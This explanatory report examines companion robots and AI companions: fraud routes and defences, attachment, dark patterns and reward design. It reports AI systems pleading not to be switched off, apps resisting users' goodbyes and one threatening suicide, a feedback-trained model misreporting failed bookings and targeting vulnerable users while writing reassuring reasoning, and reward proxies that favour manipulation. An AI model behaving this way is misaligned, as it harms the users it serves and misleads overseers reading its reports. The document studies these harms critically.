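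The researchers scored obedience at 100% for immediate compliance and lower if the robot had to repeat itself. The 16 people in the analysis averaged 90% for requests that they as a group considered socially appropriate and 75% for the others. They went on obeying the robot even though their rating of its integrity fell during the session. Nine of them also kept its secret from the experimenter, which is worrying because a fraudster usually wants the victim not to tell her family. But the experiment did not include a robot with an unfamiliar face, so it does not show how much of the obedience came from the resemblance.

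The experiment closest to a companion robot's normal setting is by Salem and colleagues. A home robot asked people to do odd things, such as throw away someone's letters. Booth and colleagues report that nobody carried out the requests that breached digital privacy, but another account of the experiment describes people complying with a request to use somebody else's computer. Until this conflict is resolved, the experiment does not show whether people would comply with such requests.

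All of this research involved brief meetings, and most of the participants were young or middle-aged. The average age was 21 at Harvard and 31 in the treasure hunt. Trust may grow with time, as Andriella and colleagues cite an experiment by van Maris and colleagues in which people tended to trust a robot more in later sessions than in earlier ones. An owner who has lived with a robot for three years might therefore do more for it than a student does for a stranger's robot, although she has also had more time to notice its mistakes, which might lower her trust.

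### A dishonest maker or seller

A dishonest maker could commit fraud without breaking into any system, because it already writes the robot's lines, holds the profiles of all its customers and may supply the voice as well. Hartzog points out that one decision to make a robot manipulative can affect thousands or millions of people. That scale also makes the fraud easier to discover, because every customer's robot could provide evidence.

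The deception may begin before the sale, when the seller has no profile to exploit and relies on what buyers already believe. Many people get their ideas about robots from films, so they may accept an exaggerated claim. Hartzog describes a fundraising video for a home robot in which the company Robotbase simulated advanced speech recognition that did not yet exist. The chief executive said the video was not an actual demonstration but showed what customers would get by the end of the year. A maker who sincerely expects to deliver is not committing fraud, but a buyer who takes the video for a demonstration is still mistaken. That mistake could have serious consequences if, for example, a daughter leaves her mother alone because a video shows a robot noticing a fall.

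After the sale, a company could pass off a remotely operated robot as one that works by itself. The owner would then tell a member of staff things she meant to tell only a machine, as the participants with iCub might have done. Hartzog compares this with pretexting, in which someone gets private information by pretending to be a person entitled to it. He is conjecturing that a company might use a companion robot this way, but he documents a similar deception on ordinary computers. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer-protection agency, charged several companies over a fake software registration page that collected users' personal information.

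Kubota and colleagues illustrate the risk in dementia care with an invented exchange. A robot asks a woman to buy a meal kit that the robot's company sponsors, then asks for her credit card details, and she gives them. This is aggressive selling to a vulnerable person if the kit arrives at the advertised price, but it is fraud if the company never sends the kit or keeps charging her without permission. She might not be able to tell the difference, because she may not remember placing the order.

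An independent test before the sale could catch false claims about what a robot can do. After the sale, the best place to stop a dishonest maker is at the point of payment, because the maker controls everything the robot says but not the customer's bank.

### An outsider who takes over the robot

Someone who takes over a companion robot also gains the user's trust in it. The widow knows the robot's voice, it has been right about her tablets for two years, and she has no reason to think that somebody else is now choosing its words. If the robot speaks like her daughter, the intruder can use that voice without having to copy it. The intruder may also get her profile if it is stored on the robot.

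Security researchers have shown that real products can be hacked. Wolfert and colleagues cite a 2017 report by Cerrudo and Apa, which found that an intruder could receive camera images from the robot Pepper and the smaller Nao. They also cite a 2019 study by DeMarinis and colleagues, which found that the Robot Operating System, widely used software for building robots, was particularly vulnerable to attack. Booth and colleagues mention demonstrations of attacks on household robots and a surgical robot. Toys such as the talking doll Hello Barbie and some connected teddy bears have had similar problems.

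These findings are at least seven years old. They show that companies have sold robots and toys with poor security, but a current ElliQ or U1 might be much better protected or have new weaknesses. Only a test of the particular model can show how secure it is, and the result can change with each software update.

An intruder could also exploit a robot's video calls. Hartzog describes a 2010 warning by Riek and Watson that someone could secretly alter what a caller appeared to say, or impersonate the caller. They were speculating about telepresence robots, which let a person see, hear and speak at a distance. The warning is more plausible now because copying a voice has become much easier since then.

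Odd behaviour might alert the owner to a takeover, but she could easily mistake it for a fault, since software updates and language models can also change how a robot talks. The maker is better placed to prevent an intrusion, by fixing known weaknesses and limiting what anyone can make the robot do remotely. If the robot can't make payments, an intruder has to persuade the owner to pay some other way, which gives her bank or family a chance to notice.

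### An outsider who steals the record

A thief who has only the record cannot directly use the owner's trust in the robot, but he can use the details the record contains. The widow might be suspicious of a stranger who rang about an unpaid medical bill, but less so if he knew which hospital she had attended and that her sister rang on Sundays. The record could also help him pass an identity check at her bank, since Aroyo and colleagues' robot collected much the same kind of information that banks ask for in these checks.

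A thief could also use stored recordings to clone voices, possibly including that of a daughter who visited the user and never agreed to be recorded. If the robot already spoke in the daughter's voice, the thief might be able to steal the cloned voice itself. In the listening tests, people often accepted a cloned voice as the original speaker's, though none of those tests involved a close relative.

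Older people are already frequent targets and victims of scams, as Hartzog notes, but he is referring to ordinary fraud, which requires no robot. Phone scams that use a cloned voice do not require one either, so figures for these crimes do not measure robot fraud. Records stolen from a robot would plausibly make such calls more successful, but this is conjecture.

Stanford CIS's *These are the ways robots deceive us* quotes Hartzog as saying that home robots will have a much more detailed picture than websites do of what appeals to people and of biases that would be easy to exploit. A companion robot's record may show when its owner is lonely or confused. A thief with thousands of these records could find the people least likely to question a fraudulent call, so a large central store is more dangerous than the same information kept in separate homes.

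The maker can stop this fraud by protecting the record or by not keeping it. After a theft, the user's best remaining defence is to check who is calling before she acts. She cannot be on her guard if nobody tells her that her information has been stolen, so a maker who discovers a leak should tell users and their families what the thief could now know, in terms they can use. A warning such as "Someone may ring who knows about your operation" is more useful than a notice that some data may have been affected.

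### A relative or carer who controls the robot

A relative or carer may have the most complete access. They may have set up the robot, chosen its reminders and given it their own voice, as many of the caregivers in Moharana and colleagues' workshops wanted. They also know a lot about the user without reading the record. Kubota and colleagues note that dementia leaves people particularly susceptible to financial abuse and exploitation, so the danger exists even without a robot.

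The robot could make the abuse more persistent because it does not get tired or embarrassed. For example, a nephew might have it tell his aunt every morning that she owes him money for repairs. She may doubt him when he says it, but if the robot repeats it in a neutral voice between the weather forecast and the reminder to take her tablets, it may sound like an established fact. This example is conjecture, and the experiments on trust did not test anything like it, because their participants did not live with the robot or depend on the person controlling it.

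Not every lie about money is exploitation. A daughter whose mother keeps ordering the same coat might tell the robot to say that the catalogue company has closed. The nephew's message and the daughter's are both false, and a software filter could not easily tell them apart. They differ in where the money goes, and someone has to check the accounts to find that out.

Passwords and encryption would do little to stop the nephew, because he is an authorised user. A log of who changed the robot's instructions would help if he could not delete it and somebody else read it. A care worker or another relative could also occasionally ask the aunt, without him in the room, what the robot has been telling her.

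### Defences

The door experiments suggest that telling users to be careful is not enough, since the students had seen signs and an email, and the staff in Ghent had strict instructions. People can learn to recognise a familiar scam, such as an email that offers a share of a foreign fortune in return for a fee, but someone with dementia may forget what they learned. Defences should therefore work even when the user believes the lie.

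The table compares four defences against each kind of wrongdoer. The entries are reasoned judgements and do not come from tests with companion robots.

| Defence | Dishonest maker | Intruder controlling the robot | Caller with a stolen record | Relative or carer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit at the bank | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Caps the loss | Fails if the relative can raise it |
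| A second person's approval | Helps | Helps | Helps | Fails if the relative is that person |
| Calling back on a known number | Little help | Helps if the user has a separate telephone | Helps | Little help |
| Keeping the record in the robot | Helps if the maker cannot read it | Little help | Removes the central copy | Little help |

The simplest precaution is for the robot to have no access to money. It doesn't need a bank card to offer company, and the user or their family can pay the subscription separately. If the robot does need to buy things, the bank should enforce the spending limit, because anyone who controls the robot might be able to change a limit in its settings.

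A limit also has to cover a long enough period. Someone who stays under a cap of $50 a week can still take $2,600 in a year. The bank could add a monthly or yearly cap, or ask for confirmation the first time money goes to a new recipient.

A second person's approval is useful because that person has not spent months with the robot and may recognise a request that makes no sense. But an 82-year-old who can manage her own money may resent having to ask her son before buying a birthday present. A reasonable compromise is to require approval only for large or unusual payments and to let her choose the approver while she can. If one relative controls the robot, the approver should be somebody else. The approval request must also reach the approver through a channel that the robot does not control, or an intruder could fake the approval.

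Secrecy can defeat this protection. In the experiment with Ishiguro's double, nine of 16 people kept quiet because the robot had asked them to. Makers could prohibit their robots from asking users to hide anything about money from their families or banks. An intruder could remove this rule, but a family who knew about it would recognise a request for secrecy as a sign that something was wrong.

In a call-back check, the user ends a suspicious call and rings the person the caller claimed to be, using a number she already had. This works however good the copied voice is. She should make the call on her own telephone and take the number from a written list. If an intruder controls the robot and she asks it to ring her daughter, she may reach the intruder again. If the user cannot follow this procedure, her family could have calls from unknown numbers sent to a relative first.

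Local storage keeps the record in the robot instead of on the maker's servers, so a thief who gets into one robot gets only one person's record. *From Framework to Reliable Practice* (2025) describes a university reception robot, ARI, that combined local storage with an encrypted network connection and software that ran in isolated compartments. Its users saw it as safe and trustworthy, which is encouraging for public acceptance, but a visitor to a reception desk cannot judge whether a system would withstand an attack.

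A maker's claim that a robot stores data locally may also be only partly true. It would be only partly true of Kim, a talking robot head that sends conversations to an outside service. A family should therefore ask what data leaves the house as well as where the record is kept. They should also ask how to erase the record, because a burglar who took the robot would otherwise get the record too.

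## How attachment forms and how makers can exploit it

A company can profit from a user's affection for its robot without lying to the user. If a widow has grown fond of her robot and its maker doubles the subscription price, she may pay simply because she would miss it. Attachment is an emotional bond that leads someone to seek the robot's company and to feel its absence. Researchers call such a bond parasocial when only one side is capable of it, like a viewer's fondness for a television presenter. *Knowledge Isn't Power* warns that social robots are well placed to use such bonds to influence what people do.

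### How attachment builds up

A talking companion robot often speaks first. ElliQ does this regularly, so its owner gets used to being asked how she slept without having to decide to use a machine. Some chatbots go further. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had begun romances with AI companions as young adults, 13 of whom also supplied extracts from their chats. Several said the software had initiated the romance. One woman's chatbot ended an essay it had written by thanking its "human partner", then asked whether she was willing, and she said yes.

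Memory makes these conversations feel like a relationship. Leibo and colleagues cite a two-month study by Ligthart and colleagues in which companion robots with a lasting memory engaged children more. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees said that as her chatbot learned about her, it "became more than a tool". Another took her companion's recall of small details as a sign that he genuinely cared. When a friend remembers someone's bad back, it usually shows concern, and people don't easily stop reading memory that way, even though a program can retrieve a stored sentence without caring about anyone.

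A robot that appears to have feelings gives its user a way to care for it. The Hyodol doll tells its owner that it has been waiting all day, which encourages her to make up for her absence. One interviewee told her chatbot every morning that she loved it, and it kept asking whether she really did. She came to think that it might need company more than she did. Apparent feelings may have a stronger effect when the machine has a body. Andriella and colleagues cite an experiment by Kwak and colleagues in which children felt significantly more empathy for a physical robot than for its on-screen version.

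A body also allows touch. "Once I touched it, I couldn't let go," one person told the Taipei Times (2018) about PARO, a robot baby seal. According to Quartz, PARO gurgles and turns towards people who stroke it and talk softly, and if they speak sharply, it switches to behaviour more likely to please them. The choice of animal helps, because hardly anyone has a bad memory of a baby seal, whereas a robot dog might remind someone of a bite.

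Finally, the robot is available at night, when the owner's family is asleep. A personalised robot also stores more about its owner with each conversation, so its next approach can be more personal, which gives the owner more reason to respond. Interviews cannot show how much each of these features contributes to attachment, because most products combine several.

### What users gain

The best evidence of benefit concerns PARO, a robotic seal that doesn't build a profile of its user. *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms* (Moyle et al., 2017) reports a trial with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Australia's public medical research council funded the trial. The researchers randomly assigned each home to PARO, PARO with its robotic functions turned off, or usual care. Residents in the first two groups had the seal for 15 minutes three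 times a week for ten weeks.

In video recordings, residents with the working robot seal showed more pleasure and less agitation than those who had usual care. They also looked at it and talked to it more than residents with the inactive one did. But the working seal was not clearly better than the inactive one for mood or agitation, and a standard agitation questionnaire showed no difference between the groups. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having something soft to hold. The electronics clearly added engagement, which is good for a withdrawn resident but which a maker would also want to increase for its own reasons.

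In a smaller New Zealand trial, *The Psychosocial Effects of a Companion Robot* (2013), Robinson and colleagues compared care-home residents who had sessions with PARO with others who did the usual activities. Loneliness fell in the PARO group, but the trial had only 40 residents. It also had no comparison with an inactive PARO, so the improvement could have come from the novelty of the sessions.

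PARO's inventor, Takanori Shibata, told the Taipei Times that the robot took more than ten years and about $20 million in government support to develop. The newspaper also reported that robots had not yet reduced staff costs or working hours at Shin-tomi, a Japanese care home that used several kinds of them. Comfort for residents can justify the expense, but a government that hopes to save on carers needs evidence that robots reduce staffing costs.

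The evidence for ElliQ is weaker. In 2023, New York State's Office for the Aging, which supplies the robots to residents, announced a 95% reduction in loneliness. That figure appears to be the share of users who said the robot helped, not a 95% fall in a loneliness score. The agency gave no comparison group, and it has an interest in showing that its programme works. People who accept a talking robot and keep it are also likely to be those who enjoy it.

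Bang Chun-ja's praise for her Hyodol doll is good evidence that she values it, but it doesn't show how much the doll helped her, because many people's depression eases over time. To estimate the doll's effect, researchers would need to compare its users with similar people who received something else, such as a weekly phone call.

Chatbots without a body may also relieve loneliness. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, report that earlier work found this effect and attributed it to people feeling heard. In one of their earlier studies, 314 participants talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, which is too short to tell us much about someone who keeps a companion for years.

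### Dependence and human contact

Andriella and colleagues use a case from a magazine article, in which an older person in a care home refused to sleep without PARO, to illustrate how a robot can erode a person's independence. This is a single second-hand case, and wanting a familiar object at bedtime isn't alarming. Still, the resident could lose a night's sleep if the robot's motor broke or the home decided to share it with another ward.

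People who depend on a robot can also lose skills. If a robot always reminds a woman what day it is, she may stop checking the calendar and lose confidence that she could manage without help. Andriella and colleagues warn that makers are unlikely to notice, because a system that measures how often people accept its help will record her reliance as success. Detecting the loss requires occasionally asking her to do some things unaided.

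The evidence from software is mixed. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* cites a randomised trial in which, for some groups, investing in an AI companion took time and energy away from other people. But *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a 21-day trial that assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Someone can therefore miss a companion badly without the compulsion that people associate with addiction.

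Surveys of users are hard to interpret. The same paper cites a sample in which 90% of student users of AI companions were lonely, against 53% of comparable students. This could mean companions make people lonely, or that lonely people seek them out. The paper favours the second explanation and suggests that a companion is a lifeline for some students in acute distress.

Whether a user keeps up human contact matters more than how strong the attachment is. If a widow loves her robot and still goes to her sister's on Sundays, the robot has probably added to her life. Some of the chatbots in Chen and Hiniker's interviews worked against users' relationships with other people. When a young woman's parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand what it meant to her, and promised always to support her. Another woman's companion objected so much to her boyfriend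 that she began calling him her best friend. The companion later sent messages to her phone asking why she was with someone else.

Older people may get fewer visits because their relatives believe the robot keeps them company, as the nurse Oh Sun-hwa feared. A loneliness questionnaire might not reveal this if the robot is comforting enough. An evaluation should therefore also count visits, calls and outings before and after the robot arrives, and compare them with those of similar people who have no robot.

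Some people don't want a companion robot. Andriella and colleagues note that some older adults find it infantilising and undignified when others impose one on them. A trial that counts only participants who finish will underrepresent these people.

### Manipulation and welcome persuasion

Manipulation is influence that exploits a person's thinking or feelings for ends she would not endorse on reflection. In Andriella and colleagues' definition, these ends are mainly those of the system or its designer. They accept influence that serves the user's own goals, is transparent, and leaves her free to make an informed refusal.

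Suppose the widow wants to walk more and asks her robot to be persistent. The next day it says, "You told me to push you. Shall we do ten minutes?" She may find this annoying, but it is welcome persuasion, because she chose the goal, knows what the robot is doing and can say no. If the robot instead says that it will be sad unless she stays in and talks, and its maker earns more when she talks longer, it is manipulating her, even if it asks just as gently.

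Cases are harder to judge when a robot uses a bad method for a good goal. A robot might get her to take her tablets by saying that it will worry all night if she doesn't. This serves her own wish to stay well, but the robot hides how it is influencing her and makes refusal feel unkind. This may not be manipulation in the strict sense, but it fails Andriella and colleagues' test for acceptable influence. The robot should first try something honest, such as explaining what the tablets are for.

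Manipulation is also different from deception. A robot can make someone feel guilty with a true statement, such as "You haven't spoken to me since Tuesday." Whether simulated affection is itself deceptive is a separate question. Manipulation can also emerge from the way a system learns, without a designer intending it.

### How makers can turn affection into data and money

A dark pattern is a design feature that leads users to act against their wishes, to the maker's advantage. Familiar examples are a hard-to-find cancellation button and an opt-out labelled "No, I like paying full price". In a companion, a dark pattern can be part of the relationship itself. Chen and Hiniker call such features "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they exploit people's impulse to form and look after relationships.

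Makers can use a robot's cuteness to obtain information. *Knowledge Isn't Power* notes that children tell robots secrets they would not share with an adult. A shy child may benefit from having a robot to talk to, and a cute robot isn't manipulative just because people confide in it. The design becomes exploitative if the maker uses the robot's harmless appearance to collect secrets that the child or a parent would have kept from the company.

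Makers can also use affection to sell products. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees, lonely on a trip, sent her companion a photograph of where she was. It recommended a good Hunan restaurant nearby, which she later found. When she asked how it knew, it claimed to have eaten there with colleagues on a business trip. She knew this was made up, but it made her feel less lonely. Nobody appears to have paid for that recommendation, but a company could sell such recommendations, and unlike most advertisements, they would come from a companion the user loves. A clear "this is an advertisement" before the suggestion would help most users, though perhaps not someone who forgets the warning before the suggestion is finished.

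Some makers charge a subscription for fuller access to a companion. Global Times' *New regulations reshaping how people interact with AI companions* cites Lin Jing, a 20-year-old student in Wuhan, who said she had paid several hundred yuan a month to unlock more advanced interactions (100 yuan is about $15). Charging for a service is not exploitation, since servers and staff cost money, but subscriptions are risky because a customer becomes more attached after she signs up. By the second year, she may be paying mainly to avoid a loss she did not foresee when she agreed to the price. A fair contract would fix future prices in advance and would not sell basic conversation and memories as optional extras.

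Companies already compete to sell AI companionship. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) cites a rise in active AI companion apps from 16 in 2022 to 337 in July 2025. Its own examination of five popular apps found substantial dark patterns and many game-like features. The apps have no robot bodies, but robot makers that add paid companionship could copy their designs.

### A robot that asks to stay on

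A robot's pleas are the best-studied way of exploiting attachment. Horstmann, Bock and colleagues tested one on 85 people, nearly all students (*Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, 2018). Each person spent about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with others. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the conversation.

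A loudspeaker then told the participants that they could switch the robot off if they liked. The robot begged 43 of them not to and said it was scared. Thirteen of these 43 (30%) left it on, compared with one of the 42 (2%) whose robot stayed silent. People who switched it off hesitated for 10.0 seconds on average if it had objected, and 4.7 seconds if it had not.

A friendlier conversation did not make people significantly more likely to leave the robot on, nor did it make them hesitate longer. People hesitated longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when the businesslike robot suddenly begged not to be switched off, compared with 6.2 seconds when the friendly one did. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with people's impression of the robot as a machine. Some of the effect was therefore probably surprise, which would wear off if the robot pleaded every night.

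The participants' reasons also varied. Some felt sorry for the robot or did not want to act against its will, while others were curious about what it would do next or afraid of doing something wrong. Thirty of the 43 switched it off anyway. The experiment shows that one sentence from a robot can change what a sizeable minority of people do after ten minutes with it, but not how a plea would affect someone who has lived with the robot for three years.

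A woman may want to turn off a companion robot so that its camera isn't running while she undresses. If the robot pleads to stay on and she agrees, she gives up some privacy to spare feelings that it probably doesn't have. Makers have no good reason to let a companion robot object to being turned off.

### Apps that resist a goodbye

People often say goodbye to chatbots, so the software can detect when they are about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and in more than half of the longest ones. They then tested how six popular companion apps each responded to 200 farewells. GPT-4o, a language model, played the user for four exchanges before sending a goodbye.

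| App | Manipulative replies, out of 200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 118 | 59% |
| Talkie | 114 | 57% |
| Replika | 62 | 31% |
| Character.ai | 53 | 26.5% |
| Chai | 27 | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0 | 0% |

The first five average 37.4%, the figure De Freitas and colleagues report. Adding Flourish, a wellness app, lowers the average to 31%. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included implying that the companion would suffer or describing it as physically holding the user back. The replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship. Flourish's result shows that a companion app can let users leave without these tactics. It does not prove that the other companies chose these replies deliberately, since a language model can produce clingy replies without anyone scripting them.

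De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the farewell | Average further messages | Average further time |
|---|---|---|
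| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 98 seconds |
| Describes itself grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered it | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Says the user is leaving too early | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Says it needs the user and exists only for them | 0.93 | 42 seconds |

All five replies kept people longer than the polite goodbye. The most effective one raised the number of messages nearly 16-fold on these averages, although De Freitas and colleagues put the maximum at 14-fold. It kept people 82 seconds longer, which is small for one evening but would give a company with a million users almost 23,000 more hours of attention.

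Curiosity explained much of the effect of the promised secret, and anger explained some of the extra messages, in which people told the chatbot off. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Guilt had no measurable role, perhaps because the participants had only just met the chatbot. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it, as when one person told a chatbot that had grabbed their arm that they might be back after eight.

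Ordinary turn-taking may explain part of the result. The polite goodbye closed the conversation, whereas the offer of one more thing invited a reply, as almost any question would. A comparison with a harmless question, such as whether the user had plans for tomorrow, would separate this effect from emotional pressure.

A final experiment found that the same tactics made people more likely to say they would abandon the app and speak badly of it, especially if the language was needy or coercive. That gives app makers some reason to stop. The maker of a companion robot would have less reason to stop if a daughter or a state agency pays for it, since the payer may never hear the robot plead.

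Chen and Hiniker's interviews show how this can feel after months. One woman had decided to delete an app, but the farewell conversation made her doubt her decision. Another tried to leave a possessive companion, and it told her it would kill itself. She was frightened even though she knew it was not a person. A different user had based the character on a mentally ill figure in a novel, so the company may not have planned the threat, although its service delivered it. The interviews cannot show how common such threats are, because there were only 16 interviewees, who had answered online appeals or posted publicly about their relationships.

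### What may carry over to a robot

None of these app studies involved a physical robot. De Freitas and colleagues' participants typed to an unfamiliar chatbot in a browser, and Chen and Hiniker's interviewees were young adults, whereas many users of companion robots are over 80.

A robot may have a stronger effect than an app. A person can close an app and put the phone away, but a robot on the kitchen table can turn its head and speak again as its owner gets ready to leave. Horstmann and colleagues' experiment suggests that a physical robot's pleas can work. Many participants in the goodbye experiment were polite to a few lines of text, and they might well be at least as polite to a robot with a face.

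Evidence on whether a physical body makes a companion more engaging is mixed. Andriella and colleagues cite an experiment in which people responded more strongly to a physical game companion than to its projection on a wall and preferred to play with it again. But another experiment found that having a body made no significant difference to how attractive or involving children found a companion. Repetition may also weaken a robot's plea, particularly if its owner has heard the same words every evening for a year.

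A widow who stays home because her robot seems upset may miss lunch with her sister, while an app user who stays for another minute loses only that minute. Researchers could test whether this happens by having a familiar robot respond either neutrally or with mild disappointment when its owner mentions going out, and recording whether she still goes. They would need her consent beforehand and should leave out anything as harsh as the app tactics.

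### When the company ends the service

A company can also hurt attached users by leaving the market. Moxie was a talking robot for young children that cost about $800. In December 2024 its American maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing because an investment had fallen through. The robot relied on the company's servers for conversation, so the closure threatened to leave families with a companion that could no longer talk. Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain this to their children, and later offered software that let technically skilled owners run the robot from their own computers.

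*When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Moxie as a case in which a company encouraged attachment without preparing users for losing the robot, and caused substantial distress. A six-year-old may not understand bankruptcy, and could think that a friend who stops answering is ill or angry, or has left because of something the child did.

The largest recent withdrawal involved software. On 10 April 2026, five Chinese agencies issued rules, effective 15 July, for services that simulate human personality and emotional contact. Tencent removed custom companions from its Yuanbao app in June. *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen would disable its humanlike characters on 10 July and users would lose their settings and past conversations. ByteDance's Doubao chose 15 July but let users view their data until 15 October.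 NetEase planned to close its companion app Miaoshi entirely on 14 July, according to ABP Live's *China Is Shutting Down AI Girlfriends And Virtual Family Members*.

The rules did not require all of this. Yuan and colleagues point out that other companion services kept running with adjustments, and that the rules did not prescribe a single way to withdraw. So the companies had some choice about how much notice to give and what users could keep.

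Li Linlin, 24, exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She told ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) that she never got to say goodbye before losing him and cried for days afterwards. ByteDance directed its users to another of its apps for building AI characters, but she said it wasn't the same. In The Straits Times' *'Like my lover'*, another user who had spent more than two years with a companion compared him to family.

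Many people tried to rescue their companions. Yuan and colleagues analysed 89 posts on the Chinese platform RedNote, together with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies. Users copied their chat histories, moved to other services or rebuilt the characters on their own computers, but a saved record did not necessarily bring back shared memories or a familiar way of talking. Users noticed the difference even though the original companion was also a program. A maker faces the same difficulty when it imitates a person from diaries and messages.

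These accounts come from people who cared enough to post or speak to a reporter, so they cannot show how most users reacted. A 16-year-old who had used Doubao's companions to pass the time and talk over problems told Global Times that he just stopped using the service. The grief does not prove that the rules were wrong, since they were partly meant to prevent such dependence. But ending a relationship abruptly also causes harm, which a gradual withdrawal might have reduced.

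*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) reports that no major platform had deliberately designed for the loss of a companion. It studied discussions in five online communities and found that people's reactions depended partly on whom they held responsible and whether the loss seemed final. It recommends explicit closure and help in returning to human relationships. In practice, a company could announce an end date, let users export their conversations, and have the companion say a plain goodbye without asking to be saved.

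A robot's owner would have a further problem when the service ends, because the body stays behind. A silent doll that used to greet her might comfort her or remind her daily of the loss. If it also managed her medication, she would need another system before the service ended. Andriella and colleagues argue that makers should plan for this and help users regain their independence. PARO would be less affected if its maker closed, since it responds to touch and sound without an online conversation service. Before buying a talking robot, a family should ask what it can still do without the company's servers.

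## How the robot's learning goal helps or harms its user

A companion robot can end up pleading with its user even though nobody at its manufacturer wanted this. Reinforcement learning trains software to increase a number, and no sensor can measure whether the robot's company has made the user better off. Engineers therefore use a proxy reward, which is a substitute they can count, such as minutes of conversation, accepted suggestions or thumbs-up ratings.

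### A reward that counts minutes

Suppose a robot can end the evening in two ways. The numbers are invented.

| What the robot does at bedtime | Further conversation | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Says goodnight | 5 minutes | +2 |
| Pleads with her to stay | 12 minutes | −1 |

A robot trained to maximise minutes of conversation tries both behaviours, finds that pleading produces more than twice as much conversation, and pleads from then on. The last column has no effect on what it learns because nobody has measured it. After a year of pleading, the maker's records show 73 hours of bedtime conversation instead of 30, which looks like a success, but the user's total benefit is −365 instead of +730.

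The time a user spends with the robot is a reasonable measure to train it on. If the robot can tell a dull story or a good one, the user will probably listen longer to the good one, and the robot should tell it. The measure fails only for choices where more time means less benefit to the user. Training tends to steer the robot towards these choices, because pleading with the user to stay is an easy way to get more time.

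The maker could add the user's benefit to the reward. If each unit of benefit counts as much as w minutes, saying goodnight scores 5 + 2w and pleading scores 12 − w, so the robot says goodnight when w is above 7/3. But the maker would still have to find out how much each evening benefited the user.

Real products can have weaker versions of this problem. ElliQ's availability score predicts whether its owner will respond, not whether she will be glad she did. The software also ranks health goals before the robot speaks, so the score doesn't determine everything the robot does.

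### Help that replaces ability

A robot can also harm its user by helping too much. Andriella and colleagues warn that the user's growing reliance on the robot may count as success by the maker's own measures.

Suppose the widow fills her weekly pill box correctly 80% of the time when the robot only reminds her, and 100% of the time when it talks her through every tablet. A robot rewarded for correct boxes will talk her through it every week. If she loses 2% of her remaining skill each week for lack of practice, after six months she would fill the box correctly only 47% of the time with just a reminder. The benefit of talking her through it would have grown from 20 percentage points to 53. If the robot then checks whether she still needs help, it will find that she does, but the check will not show that the robot contributed to her decline.

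With medication, this may be an acceptable trade-off, since mistakes are dangerous and a woman with dementia might lose the skill anyway. It is harder to justify when the robot always chooses her radio programme. Andriella and colleagues' general test is whether the help increases a person's ability to act or replaces their judgement and effort.

Andriella and colleagues warn that over-helped users can develop learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they no longer expect their efforts to matter. Carers who keep passing decisions to a robot may also lose track of a patient's condition. The loss may become obvious only when someone takes the robot away. The researchers base these warnings partly on work in other fields, such as education, and do not estimate how often companion robots cause such harm.

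### Training on the user's approval

A maker that cannot measure how much the robot benefits its user might ask her whether she liked the conversation and train the robot on her answers. This can go wrong in a similar way to training it on how many minutes she spends with it, although it seems more respectful.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested such training on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers then retrained the model on the good and bad ratings and repeated the process. Before the retraining, the model behaved almost entirely well, apart from some conversations in which users asked for advice.

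Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence when the simulated user wanted encouragement. It learned to say that a booking had gone through when its booking tool had failed, because the user could not see the failure and rated bad news poorly. It learned to leave out the drawbacks when users were unsure whether to try something harmful. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

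In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy conversations with a mixed population in which only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and gave them that encouragement, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

This follows from the reward. Encouraging every user would lose approval from 98% of them, and encouraging none would miss the approval of the other 2%, so the model scores highest by telling the two groups apart. The descriptions often portrayed the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the result held even without such labels.

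A companion robot would have better clues to who is susceptible than these short descriptions, because its user model may record how lonely its owner is, what she worries about and when she gives in. If a maker trained its robots on the approval of 10,000 customers and 2% of them were susceptible, the robots could treat 200 people harmfully while average satisfaction rose. Standard tests might miss this, because with 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no worse than the original on tests for flattery and toxic language.

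The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful encouragement as being good for the user. An engineer who read the reasoning without checking the advice could be wrongly reassured.

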